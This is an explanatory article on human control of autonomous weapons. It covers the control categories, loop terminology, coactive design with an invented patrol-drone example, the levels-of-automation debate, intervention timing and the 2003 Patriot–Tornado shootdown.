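# Human Control of Autonomous Weapons Through Operator–Machine Interaction

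## What it means to control a weapon through interaction

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated it. People can control such a weapon by limiting beforehand what it may attack, where and for how long. An operator can also control it while it runs by making changes in response to what it reports. Interaction-centred approaches to design focus on this exchange and on how operator and machine come to depend on each other during the work. The name comes from *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR that uses it to group several design methods from the 2010s and later.

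### Weapons, operators and interfaces

The definition depends on what a weapon does rather than how it looks. A drone with no pilot on board is not autonomous in this sense if a remote pilot picks its targets, and a weapon can be autonomous without any artificial intelligence. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts the landmine among the oldest and crudest examples. Newer systems use sensors to detect heat, shape, movement or speed, and software compares the readings with a target profile, a stored description of what the weapon may attack. In either case, something in the surroundings triggers the strike, so the person who activated the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Most concerns about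 control start from this uncertainty.

Governments have settled on similar language. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts that debated these weapons in Geneva, covered systems that can “identify, select, and engage a target” without intervention. The group's final report of September 2026 also characterises these systems, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states have still not committed to binding rules.

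Control over a Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 may have been divided between people and software. Outlook India (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that operators directed the drone towards a petrol station, and that onboard software then appears to have picked the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. Three civilians died. The finding rests on recovered wreckage and the judgement of Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

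An operator is the person who works with the weapon while it is active. The commander who orders an attack and the staff who plan it are also involved in the weapon's use, and Boulanin and colleagues call all of these people “users”. The interface is the hardware and software through which operator and machine exchange information and commands. In a simple example from Puscas, the operator enters a target's coordinates, and the system returns its own coordinates and an assessment of the likely collateral damage. The operator considers this information and gives the next instruction. This is a control loop, a cycle in which someone or something senses, decides, acts and then checks the result.

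An operator far from the weapon knows its surroundings largely through the interface, and needs to get situation awareness from it. In 1995, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels, each building on the one before: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At the first level, a commander knows where the forces in an area are and what they can do. At the second, the commander understands how the arrival of several enemy aircraft affects his or her own objectives, and at the third, the commander anticipates how and where those aircraft will attack.

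In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes used the warship's Aegis air-defence system to shoot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Puscas puts much of the blame on an overcomplicated display, which gave the controllers the false impression that the aircraft was descending towards them, and also blames excessive trust in Aegis. Boulanin and colleagues, however, cite the same shootdown as an example of too little trust in a machine. This disagreement suggests that a single accident is weak evidence for a lesson about trust. The case for blaming the interface is stronger, since Boulanin and colleagues also name misleading interfaces as a source of such errors.

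### Three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues sort the measures by which people can control an autonomous weapon into three kinds:

- Control over the weapon's parameters limits its types of target, its area and duration of operation and its effects. It can include a fail-safe, for example a rule that makes the weapon stop, return or destroy itself when it leaves its permitted area.
- Control over the environment keeps civilians and other protected people away while the weapon is active, by means of exclusion zones for ships and aircraft or, on land, barriers and warnings.
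- Control through human–machine interaction lets a person supervise the weapon during use and intervene, by vetoing an attack, taking over the controls or switching the weapon off.

Limits on parameters are the clearest case of control set before use, and they assume that whatever matches the target profile will still be a lawful target when the weapon finds it. This assumption is safe enough for some targets, such as naval vessels and incoming missiles, which are military by nature and will remain so for the length of a mission. But under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, a bridge is a lawful target only while it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Similarly, a house full of enemy soldiers loses its status as a target once they stop using it, though it may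 look the same from the air.

Sensors measure physical features, but a target's legal status depends on how it is used. Civilians may also move close to a target that is still lawful, and the harm to them may now be excessive in relation to the military gain. The weapon can then satisfy every condition in its specification and still carry out an attack that its user would have had a legal duty to cancel, had they known. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that people need to be able to supervise and intervene wherever there is a clear risk of such changes, which they think includes all but the most static and predictable settings.

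The experts at the workshop behind their report disagreed about how deep this problem goes. Some thought that engineers might one day build weapons able to handle changes of context, which would reduce the need for human control during an attack. Others held that the law requires people to make value judgements, whatever the machine can do. They could point out that expected civilian deaths and expected military advantage have no common unit, so no calculation can settle when the deaths are excessive in relation to the advantage. The disagreement mattered less in practice because both camps accepted all three kinds of control as a minimum.

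Interaction alone is not enough to control a weapon. An enemy can jam the radio link, and no person can judge each of a large number of missiles arriving at once. Operators also lose attention during long watches. When supervision is weak, tighter limits on targets, area and time must compensate. Measures to control the environment also have a poor record. Fences and signs around minefields protected civilians so badly that states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Boulanin and colleagues expect every foreseeable use to need some combination of these measures, but they found no single combination that suited all the scenarios they tried.

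### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate about human control describes people's roles in terms of a “loop”. A person is “in the loop” if the machine needs their decision before it can attack, and “on the loop” if they watch a machine that can attack by itself and may step in to stop it. People are “out of the loop” when the machine attacks with no human input or oversight in real time. In this usage, a weapon with someone properly in the loop is remotely controlled, so Boulanin and colleagues do not count it as autonomous.

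Terms such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" are not agreed legal categories, and their meaning depends heavily on which loop the speaker has in mind. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a British training card made with the defence laboratory Dstl, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of airspace, switches on its own radar, detects the target and calculates an intercept. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to launch, but not if it begins after launch.

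Even when the loop is clearly defined, the labels leave out a lot, starting with how much time the operator has. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, using displays that were confusing and at times incorrect. They were "on the loop", but the same label applies to a supervisor who has ten minutes and a clear picture of the situation.

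The labels are also silent about the quality of the decision. Boulanin and colleagues use a finer scale, which they build on work by Daniele Amoroso and colleagues:

1. The person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
2. The machine offers a list of targets and the person chooses from it.
3. The machine selects a target and the person must approve the attack.
4. The machine selects and attacks unless the person vetoes or cancels.

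Only the last of these is openly autonomous. But a weapon that presents a list or requests approval is also autonomous in effect if the operator approves its proposals without thinking about them, whatever its makers call it. This seems to be the most serious gap in the vocabulary, since a technical drawing cannot show whether the operator is thinking.

Referring to "a human" in the loop also obscures how many people the work takes. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose research Boulanin and colleagues cite, proposed that a robotic system needs Nh = Nv + Np + 1 people, where Nv is the number of vehicles, Np is the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people. Errors may go unnoticed if there are fewer, and coordination suffers if there are too many. The arrangement can also change during a mission, since a weapon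 in transit may need less supervision than the same weapon when it is armed and searching for targets.

### From technology-centred to interaction-centred design

If we cannot use the labels to distinguish good supervision from bad, we have to look at the details of the interface. Puscas describes how the starting point for interface design has changed since the 1950s. At first, design was technology-centred, meaning that an interface displayed what the system's engineers considered essential. Human-centred design emerged in the 1980s to correct this. Designers began with what operators needed to know and how they worked, then tested versions with them and revised. In studies of reconnaissance drones, for example, operators wanted to “fly the camera”, that is, to put the camera where the mission needed it without attending to the aircraft. Designers therefore removed direct control of roll,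 pitch and yaw from the interfaces.

From the 2010s, researchers turned their attention to the interaction between operator and machine, partly because machines had begun to do more and to change through learning. An interface that suits the operator of a fixed machine may not suit the operator of a machine whose behaviour changes over time, and whose operator's understanding of it changes too. On the interaction-centred view, designers have to work out what operator and machine each need from the other, and design both the machine and its interface to meet those needs.

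Puscas cautions that interaction was always part of design in some form and that the principles of human-centred design still stand, so the change is one of emphasis. The earlier turn was gradual too, since designers had already proposed bringing users into the process in the 1970s. The account draws on interviews with eight experts, including Matthew Johnson, one of the originators of coactive design, and takes many of its lessons from the car industry. It is good evidence of where design research has gone, but much weaker evidence that the newer methods give people better control over weapons, which Puscas does not claim to have shown.

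The approaches that Puscas groups together are a loose family:

- Coactive design treats operator and machine as joint participants in a task and builds the machine to support their coordination.
- Dynamic task allocation assigns the riskiest and most morally weighty tasks to people and other decisions to software.
- Co-adaptive guidance lets the interface adjust to feedback from the user while the user's understanding of the system is changing as well.
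- Monitoring of the operator's state, still largely exploratory in military use, would feed signs of workload such as eye movements back into the system.
- Immersive interfaces put the operator inside a three-dimensional view of the scene during the mission, where armed forces have so far used such technology for training.

### An invented patrol drone

A hypothetical armed drone patrols a stretch of road. When its software finds a vehicle that matches its target profile, it nominates the vehicle as a possible target by sending the operator a picture, a position and a label such as "military lorry". The drone then circles while it waits for an answer. If the operator answers yes, the drone begins its attack, but the operator can still recall it up to the last abort point, after which no operator action can change the outcome. If the operator answers no or does not answer, the drone continues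 its patrol.

This drone is not strictly an autonomous weapon, because it waits for a person to decide. Changing one setting so that no response counted as approval would make it one. It would also become one in effect if the operator approved every nomination without looking.

Suppose the drone nominates a lorry as a target, and the operator sees farm workers in the back and answers no. As an immediate command, this answer stops only the current attack, and the drone will nominate a similar lorry tomorrow. A recall order during an attack also stops only that attack, provided it arrives before the last abort point.

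After several such mistakes, the operator might take over the search and leave the drone only to fly and keep the camera steady. This division of work lasts until someone changes it.

The operator could change the interface instead of the tasks, for example by displaying a thermal image beside the ordinary one. The drone's software would still nominate the same vehicles, but the operator would notice the people in the back sooner and respond differently, so the drone would attack different targets.

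The refusal may also change what the system has learned. If the software stores the operator's answers as training examples, an update to the target-recognition model could make the drone nominate fewer lorries of that type, perhaps on other roads and for operators who never saw the original picture. One button press can affect the system in more than one of these ways at once, and the operator may be aware only of the command. The screen shows the cancelled attack within moments, but the learned change may not appear until weeks later, and then only as the absence of nominations the drone would otherwise have made.

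## Designing the machine and its interface around shared work

In the patrol-drone example, adding a thermal image helps the operator notice people in the back of a lorry. A designer might discover that improvement by luck or after an accident. Coactive design is a method for finding such needs in advance, by working out what the operator and machine each lack at every step of a task and what the other could supply. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, working mainly at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) and Delft University of Technology, proposed the idea in *Coactive Design* (2011). Their 2014 paper with the same main title turned it into a procedure that engineers can follow. The researchers had robots for homes, hospitals and disaster sites in mind, so applying the method to weapons extends their work.

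### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

The word "autonomous" covers two properties. Self-sufficiency is how well a machine can do a task without help, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. The patrol drone is self-sufficient at flying its route, but it has little self-directedness in an attack because it must wait for the operator's approval. In their 2011 paper, Johnson and colleagues add a third property, how well the machine supports joint work, which can vary independently of the other two. A drone could fly perfectly and obey every order but still support joint work badly because it sends the operator only a request for a yes or no.

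The method builds on a few definitions from the 2014 paper. Capacity is everything a person or machine must itself have to perform an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources such as battery charge. Dependence exists when a person or machine lacks a capacity the activity requires in a given context. Context matters because a drone that can recognise a lorry at noon may be unable to do so at dusk.

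Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties use to manage such dependencies in a joint activity. Johnson and colleagues divide it into two kinds. Required, or "hard", interdependence covers what the work cannot go ahead without. Opportunistic, or "soft", interdependence covers optional help that makes the work faster, more reliable or more robust. The operator's approval is a hard requirement for the patrol drone, because the drone cannot attack without it. An operator's note that farmers are driving to market this morning is soft. The drone could patrol without the note, but its software could use it to hold back doubtful nominations.

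Each remedy can create new dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog, for example, then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, requiring approval for an attack makes the drone dependent on a working radio link and an attentive operator. A designer has to trace these dependencies, or the safeguard may fail at a point that nobody analysed.

Johnson and colleagues believe that handling soft interdependence well distinguishes great teams from good ones. Their early evidence came from a 2011 pilot study in which 12 people, in teams of two to eight, collected coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order. Each player could see only the contents of the room they were in. Messages that the task did not strictly require, such as progress updates and reports of where blocks were, typically made up about 60% of the communication, and became more prominent as the order grew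 more complex. Johnson and colleagues drew no firm conclusions because the study was small. All the players were human, so the study did not test whether an operator would benefit from similar messages sent by a machine.

### Fong's questioning robot

Coactive design extends collaborative control, which the roboticist Terrence Fong introduced in a 2001 thesis. When Fong's robot was unsure about an obstacle, it sent a picture to a person's handheld device with a yes-or-no question, such as "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?" The robot used the answer to decide what to do next, or decided on its own if no answer came in time.

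Earlier designs had mostly divided a job into tasks and assigned each one to either the person or the machine. Fong let both take part in the same task. This was possible because he modelled the robot's perception and reasoning separately, which gave the person specific points at which to help. Johnson and colleagues extend his model in three ways:

- The person is also an actor with senses, plans and actions of their own, so help can flow from machine to person as well.
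- Help can reach any process, including sensing and physical action, and in any order. A new observation might change a plan, a decision or the interpretation of earlier data.
- The model separates the task itself from the work of coordinating it. The interface becomes the whole boundary through which each party follows and influences the other, whatever goes on inside either of them. It therefore shapes the machine's own behaviour as well as the operator's screen.

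Fong's rule for unanswered questions suits a vehicle that, at worst, might get stuck on a rock. On the patrol drone, the same rule would count a lack of reply as permission to attack, so the designer has to make approval a hard requirement. Coactive design can describe either arrangement but gives no reason to prefer one. That choice has to be based on law, ethics or military policy.

### Enough observability, predictability and directability

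Johnson and colleagues describe what the interface must provide under three headings, each of which applies in both directions:

- **Observability** means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the task and surroundings, visible to the other, and can interpret what the other makes visible. The drone sends its picture and the time it took it. The operator's console reports whether anyone has opened the picture.
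- **Predictability** means that each party acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it, and takes the other's likely actions into account. The drone always circles while it waits. Its software allows for the time that operators usually need, and keeps enough fuel in reserve.
- **Directability** means that each party can influence the other and accept influence in return. The operator can recall the drone. The drone can display a warning that makes the operator look again.

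Directability covers suggestions and warnings as well as commands, so a machine can direct a person without having authority over them. The label "military lorry" directs the operator in this way. It may speed up a correct decision, or it may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Adding helpful prompts to a weapon's interface also gives the machine more ways to influence the person who is supposed to control it.

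The aim is enough of each property to support the chosen relationships. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and the crowded Aegis display on the USS Vincennes suggests how serious that can be. Extra controls also burden operators, who must learn them and may choose the wrong one under pressure. But the 2014 paper does not directly address how to limit the burdens of joint activity, and "enough" has no numerical threshold, so designers have to find the right amount by testing.

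### The interdependence analysis table

The main tool of coactive design is a table that leads from a task to a list of interface requirements:

1. Split the task into subtasks, as in ordinary task analysis.
2. List the capacities that each subtask requires, such as sensing, recognition, decisions and physical actions.
3. Enumerate the ways of sharing the work. Each alternative has one performer and one or more parties who could support it.
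4. Give the performer a colour for its ability to do the subtask.
5. Give each supporter a colour for the help it could provide.
6. Look for useful relationships in the colours, choose which ones to support, and write down who must observe, predict or direct what.

The colours mean different things for performers and supporters:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
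| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must supply what is missing |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

A table for the patrol drone's step of confirming a vehicle's identity might look like this, with colours as invented as the drone itself:

| Subtask and required capacity | Drone performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Drone supports |
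|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a clear view (a well-placed camera) | Green | Yellow: can suggest a better angle | Orange: knows what to look for but cannot see the road directly | Orange: must supply the picture |
| Compare the vehicle with the target profile (visual recognition) | Yellow: confuses similar lorries | Yellow: can catch errors | Yellow: can misread a poor picture | Green: can find likely matches faster |
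| Judge who is on board and how they are using the vehicle (understanding of context) | Orange: detects people but cannot tell farm workers from soldiers | Orange: must supply the judgement | Yellow: may overlook people under a cover | Yellow: can add a thermal image |
| Follow the same vehicle until the operator answers (tracking) | Yellow: may lose it behind trees | Yellow: can notice a mix-up | Orange: can follow it only on video | Orange: must supply the video |

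In the row about who is on board, the drone cannot do the work without the operator, and the operator does it more reliably with the drone's help, so the designer might make the operator the performer. For observability, the operator needs ordinary and thermal images of the same moment. For directability, the operator's answer must govern the attack, and the operator must be able to order another pass. The operator should also be able to answer "unclear", rather than having to guess yes or no when unsure. The operator must be able to predict that the drone will always ask before it attacks.

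The requirement from the tracking row is easier to miss. If the drone loses the lorry behind some trees and picks up a similar one on the other side, approval for the first lorry must not carry over to the second. The drone has to report the break in tracking and request approval again.

The designer then chooses mechanisms that meet these requirements and checks how each one affects the other entries in the table. For example, a low pass might show the people on board more clearly but interrupt the tracking. Because such side effects are common, Johnson and colleagues expect designers to repeat the process.

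The table shows a designer's assumptions but cannot correct them. If an overconfident team colours the drone's recognition green, the operator's check will look optional. The colours also record only whether each party is able to do a task, not whether it is permitted to do it. Johnson and colleagues allow rules about authority to create interdependence, so a designer can require human judgement even where the machine is capable, but that requirement has to come from outside the colour scheme.

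### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The Virtual Robotics Challenge was the first phase of a programme to develop robots for disaster response, and 26 teams from eight countries qualified. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas in three tasks:

- walking through mud, over hills and across debris
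- picking up a hose, connecting it to a spigot and turning a valve
- getting into a vehicle, driving it along a road with obstacles and getting out

Teams faced five versions of each task and had 30 minutes for each attempt. Every command and picture crossed a network with a delay of at least half a second. DARPA also limited bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions, but the IHMC team accepted a scoring penalty for using more of it so that the operator could stay involved.

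Their table for picking up the hose led to different solutions for different subtasks. The operator could not help the robot keep its balance across a half-second delay, so the team worked hard on a reliable walking algorithm. Recognising the hose was easy for a person, so they wrote no software for it. The operator dragged a virtual hose onto the real one in a three-dimensional display, which gave the robot the hose's position. Neither the operator nor the robot could position the hand with full reliability, so the team let either of them do it. A virtual arm showed each movement before the robot made it, and turned red if the real arm could not reach the position.

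The team's attempt to automate the grasp shows why they had to check the effects of each change. They first recorded a successful sequence of actions and had the robot replay it. The replay failed repeatedly because the robot could not tell whether it had gripped the hose, and the operator could no longer check. They then let the operator watch the replay step by step, but any failure still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could see the next action and then change, repeat or skip it.

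IHMC finished first with 52 of 60 possible points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34. Its robot fell 12 times. In the five hose runs, the operator corrected scripted actions an average of seven times per run. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered each time. The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and the older joint-by-joint controls for the other 1%, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without the older controls.

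A competition win is weak evidence that a design method works. The teams differed in their engineers, operators and walking software as well as their design methods, and nobody built the same system without coactive design for comparison. The account also comes from the winners, who concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without their method. The usage figures are better evidence for the narrower claim that an operator with several ways to do a step can still complete a task when the usual way fails.

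Even this claim applies only partly to weapons. The IHMC system did well because it could recover from mistakes, but nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong lorry. Flexible controls can help the patrol drone's operator only before the last abort point. DARPA's course also had no enemy trying to deceive the robot or jam its link.

### An application in the US Marine Corps

Competition results nevertheless helped bring the method to the US Marine Corps. In *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, Zach (2016) writes that the project chose to study coactive design because of the acclaim Johnson had received for this challenge and a later DARPA competition. Zach, a Marine captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, was working on an experimental system that would combine Marines with air and ground robots for reconnaissance. The initial concept used a fire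 team of four Marines.

Johnson's tables dealt with one person and one machine, so Zach had to adapt them for several of each. He broke down the steps that Marines already learn for planning a mission, from receiving an order to supervising its execution, into capacities. For each capacity, he compared different arrangements of performers and supporters. Those for developing mission plans included a Marine alone, an air or ground vehicle alone, and Marines with one or both kinds of vehicle.

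The analysis produced a detailed list of requirements, and Zach suggested that the Marine Corps consider coactive design for all its future human–machine systems. That recommendation goes further than the evidence, since he left the experiments that would validate the requirements to a separate thesis. His study shows that a military user can apply the analysis to a larger team, but not that the finished system would be easier to control. It also concerns gathering information rather than selecting targets.

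### The dispute over levels of automation

Coactive design also challenges an older way of thinking about automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation in a 1978 study of remotely operated underwater robots. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting, and at level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person. The four-step scale that Boulanin and colleagues use for weapons follows a similar pattern.

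Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that levels of autonomy are a poor basis for design. A higher level does not always mean the machine has more power. A computer that only offers options may in effect make the decision if it filters them and the person has no other way to learn what the options are. The level also depends on how we define the task, since almost any machine is "fully autonomous" if the task is small enough.

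Their most telling example for weapons is level 6, originally described as the computer informing the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The accompanying list of functions includes no way to stop it. A level's description can therefore imply a veto without specifying the information, time and controls needed to use it. An interdependence table is more likely to expose this gap because filling it in involves identifying what each party needs from the other.

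One defence of the original list is that critics expect too much of it, because Sheridan and Verplank never intended it as guidance for design, according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. This defence does not cover the later *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which offered designers “an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated”, and to what extent.

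The dispute culminated in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The issue opened with an article by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design* (2017), published online ahead of the issue, that researchers should consider abandoning the levels of automation framework.

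According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepted that experiments on levels of automation had given inconsistent results. He still considered the levels useful, thought they were the best that human-factors researchers could offer designers, and wanted more detailed models to improve their predictions. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended the approach, arguing that changes to the model could answer some of Kaber's concerns. *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) agreed with Kaber but called for richer models and more studies in the field.

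Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help. They re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which had found that the degree of automation predicted people's performance, workload and situation awareness. Only four of those studies included participants who were not students. To those four they added their own experiment with licensed nuclear-plant operators. The correlation between the degree of automation and performance on the main task under routine conditions was strongly negative in one of the five studies, perfectly positive in another and zero in the other three.

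They also reported objections from industry. Several airlines tried to define strict levels of flight-deck automation but gave them up, because pilots combine features such as the autopilot and autothrottle in ways that do not form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

This is good evidence against using levels to predict how people will perform in complex work, but it is not decisive, since there were only five studies and one was the critics' own unpublished experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning also had doubts about the ranking method behind the correlations. The tables used in coactive design have not been shown to predict performance either, because neither the Virtual Robotics Challenge nor Zach's study measured whether they do.

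Levels are still useful in rules for weapons, since a commander or a treaty can state in one sentence whether a weapon needs approval or merely allows a veto. But an engineer cannot determine from such a rule what the operator must see or how quickly a command must reach the weapon. Interdependence analysis is better suited to those questions.

### Machines as "teammates"

Johnson and colleagues want robots to work less like tools and more like "interdependent teammates". The obvious objection is that this treats machines as persons. Unlike a human teammate, the patrol drone cannot care about the outcome, make a promise or answer for a mistake. Calling it a teammate may encourage its operator to trust it like an experienced colleague, and may obscure who is responsible for an attack.

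The reply is that "teammate" is a design metaphor. It serves as a reminder to build machines that report their progress, give warnings and accept correction, none of which requires a mind. The formal definition of interdependence does not require one either. Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with a railway engine and a cargo car, which depend on each other to move goods. Jamieson and Skraaning also call teamwork a metaphor, and welcome it as a way to widen the range of questions designers ask. But they warn that focusing only on teamwork would narrow that range again.

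This reply works for the method, though its originators sometimes use stronger language than they need. In 2011, Johnson and colleagues wrote that participants in joint activity "share an obligation to coordinate". For a machine, such an obligation can only mean a requirement that its designers have set. The 2014 model also treats design considerations between the partners as symmetric, while allowing that their abilities may differ. But responsibility for an attack is not symmetric, because people have the legal duty to cancel an unlawful one.

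Designers can guard against the confusion by translating the team metaphor into plain requirements. For example, "the drone warns its teammate" can become "the console displays an alert when the thermal camera detects people" without losing any meaning. "The team decided to attack" is harder to translate because it doesn't specify who approved the target or what the drone had shown them.

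## Stopping or redirecting a system in time

An interdependence table can show that the patrol drone's operator must be able to recall it during an attack, but not whether the recall will arrive in time. The drone has to report what it is doing, the operator has to notice and respond, and the response has to take effect before the last abort point.

### The time budget of one intervention

Suppose the operator has approved an attack on a lorry, and the drone's thermal camera then detects people climbing into the back. The drone sends an alert 40 seconds before the last abort point. With invented times, the intervention might run like this:

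| Step | Seconds taken | Seconds since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| The link carries the alert to the operator | 1 | 1 |
| The operator notices it | 8 | 9 |
| The operator understands the situation and decides | 20 | 29 |
| The operator enters the recall order | 2 | 31 |
| The link carries the order to the drone | 1 | 32 |
| The drone breaks off its attack | 3 | 35 |

The recall succeeds with five seconds to spare. If the steps took more than 40 seconds, the operator would have no control over this attack, even if they had a recall button and understood the situation clearly.

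The operator accounts for 30 of the 35 seconds, so a faster link would help little. A clearer alert that cut the noticing time from eight seconds to three would save more than removing the link delay. However, a link delay of four seconds each way would bring the total to 41 seconds, which is too long. The operator would also be too late if the drone's software took six seconds longer to recognise the people, because only 34 seconds would be left.

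An average total of 35 seconds does not guarantee control, because all of these times vary. An operator who needs 26 seconds to decide misses the 40-second deadline by one second. A designer needs to know how often the total exceeds the deadline, especially when operators are tired or images are poor.

Redirecting a weapon usually takes longer than stopping it, because the operator must also decide where to send it. Separating the two commands lets the operator first order a drone to break off and then choose a new route without a deadline.

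### Several alerts and one operator

Suppose a second drone sends the same kind of alert at the same moment. The operator finishes with the first drone after 31 seconds and spends another 30 on the second. The order takes four more seconds to arrive and take effect, so the second drone breaks off after 65 seconds, which is 25 seconds too late. To stop it in time, the operator would have had to notice the second alert, decide and act within five seconds after finishing with the first.

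Researchers in human–robot interaction use a simple estimate, called fan-out, of how many machines one person can handle:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before leaving it alone. If each drone can fly for 300 seconds unattended and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can manage, is 300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11. The operator can attend to ten others while the first flies unattended, then return to it.

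This is an upper limit, which the operator reaches only if the drones' alerts are perfectly staggered. With 11 drones the operator has no free time, and any overlap between alerts causes a delay. Even four drones would be risky if their alerts came at random. In the example, an alert can wait at most five seconds, and there is roughly a one in five chance that it arrives when the operator has more than five seconds of work left on another drone. Real alerts may also cluster, for example when one convoy passes several drones.

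The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to switch between machines and regain a picture of each one's surroundings. It treats neglect time as fixed, although the attention a drone needs changes during a mission. It does not cover the quality of the operator's decisions either. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, write that the US Defense Department recognised that a lack of understanding of human decision-making was a significant barrier to networked warfare. The most serious limit for weapons is that fan-out was meant for machines whose performance declines while nobody attends to them, whereas a weapon can do irreversible harm in a few seconds of neglect.

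### Waiting for approval or acting unless vetoed

The operator had already approved the second drone's attack, so it goes ahead when the operator doesn't respond. If the drone had needed approval at that point instead, it would have circled until the operator was free. The operator would have been just as slow, but the delay would only have used 25 seconds of fuel.

The Patriot air-defence system has two firing modes, described in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes the operator can abort a missile in flight.

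Waiting for approval is the safer rule for the patrol drone because a lorry that escapes would do little immediate damage. An incoming ballistic missile allows no time to wait. Hawley considers these engagements too complex and too short for people to take part in directly, and the automatic approach had successes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units in the 2003 Iraq war engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success.

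A sensible compromise might require the operator's approval for attacks on aircraft and only allow a veto for attacks on ballistic missiles, but which rule applied would depend on how the machine classified the target. If it mistook an aircraft for a missile, the operator would have only the veto, the weaker form of control. The Patriot system made this kind of mistake in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

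According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where many more aircraft can be mistaken for missiles, and the Army initially told units not to use the mode. This changed after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the human problems of automated air defence, but his argument for caution had no effect.

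On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight towards them. Their equipment sent an identification request and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and hit a British Tornado that had just begun descending towards its base, killing the pilot and navigator.

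The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several contributory causes:

- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world, and the descending Tornado matched them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
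- The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and so saw less of the surrounding air traffic.
- Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on the threat from Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

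The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, on an Australian Army website, reports three minutes between the Tornado's classification as a missile and its destruction, including the Patriot missile's flight time. The often-repeated claim that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution does not match these accounts. The ten-second figure appears in neither the British summary nor the public summary by the Defense Science Board, whose full report is classified. It may describe one stage of an engagement, but it is not a reliable figure for how long the crew had.

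A minute was probably enough to avoid the accident. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the jet's flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, and they had learned to fire early. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

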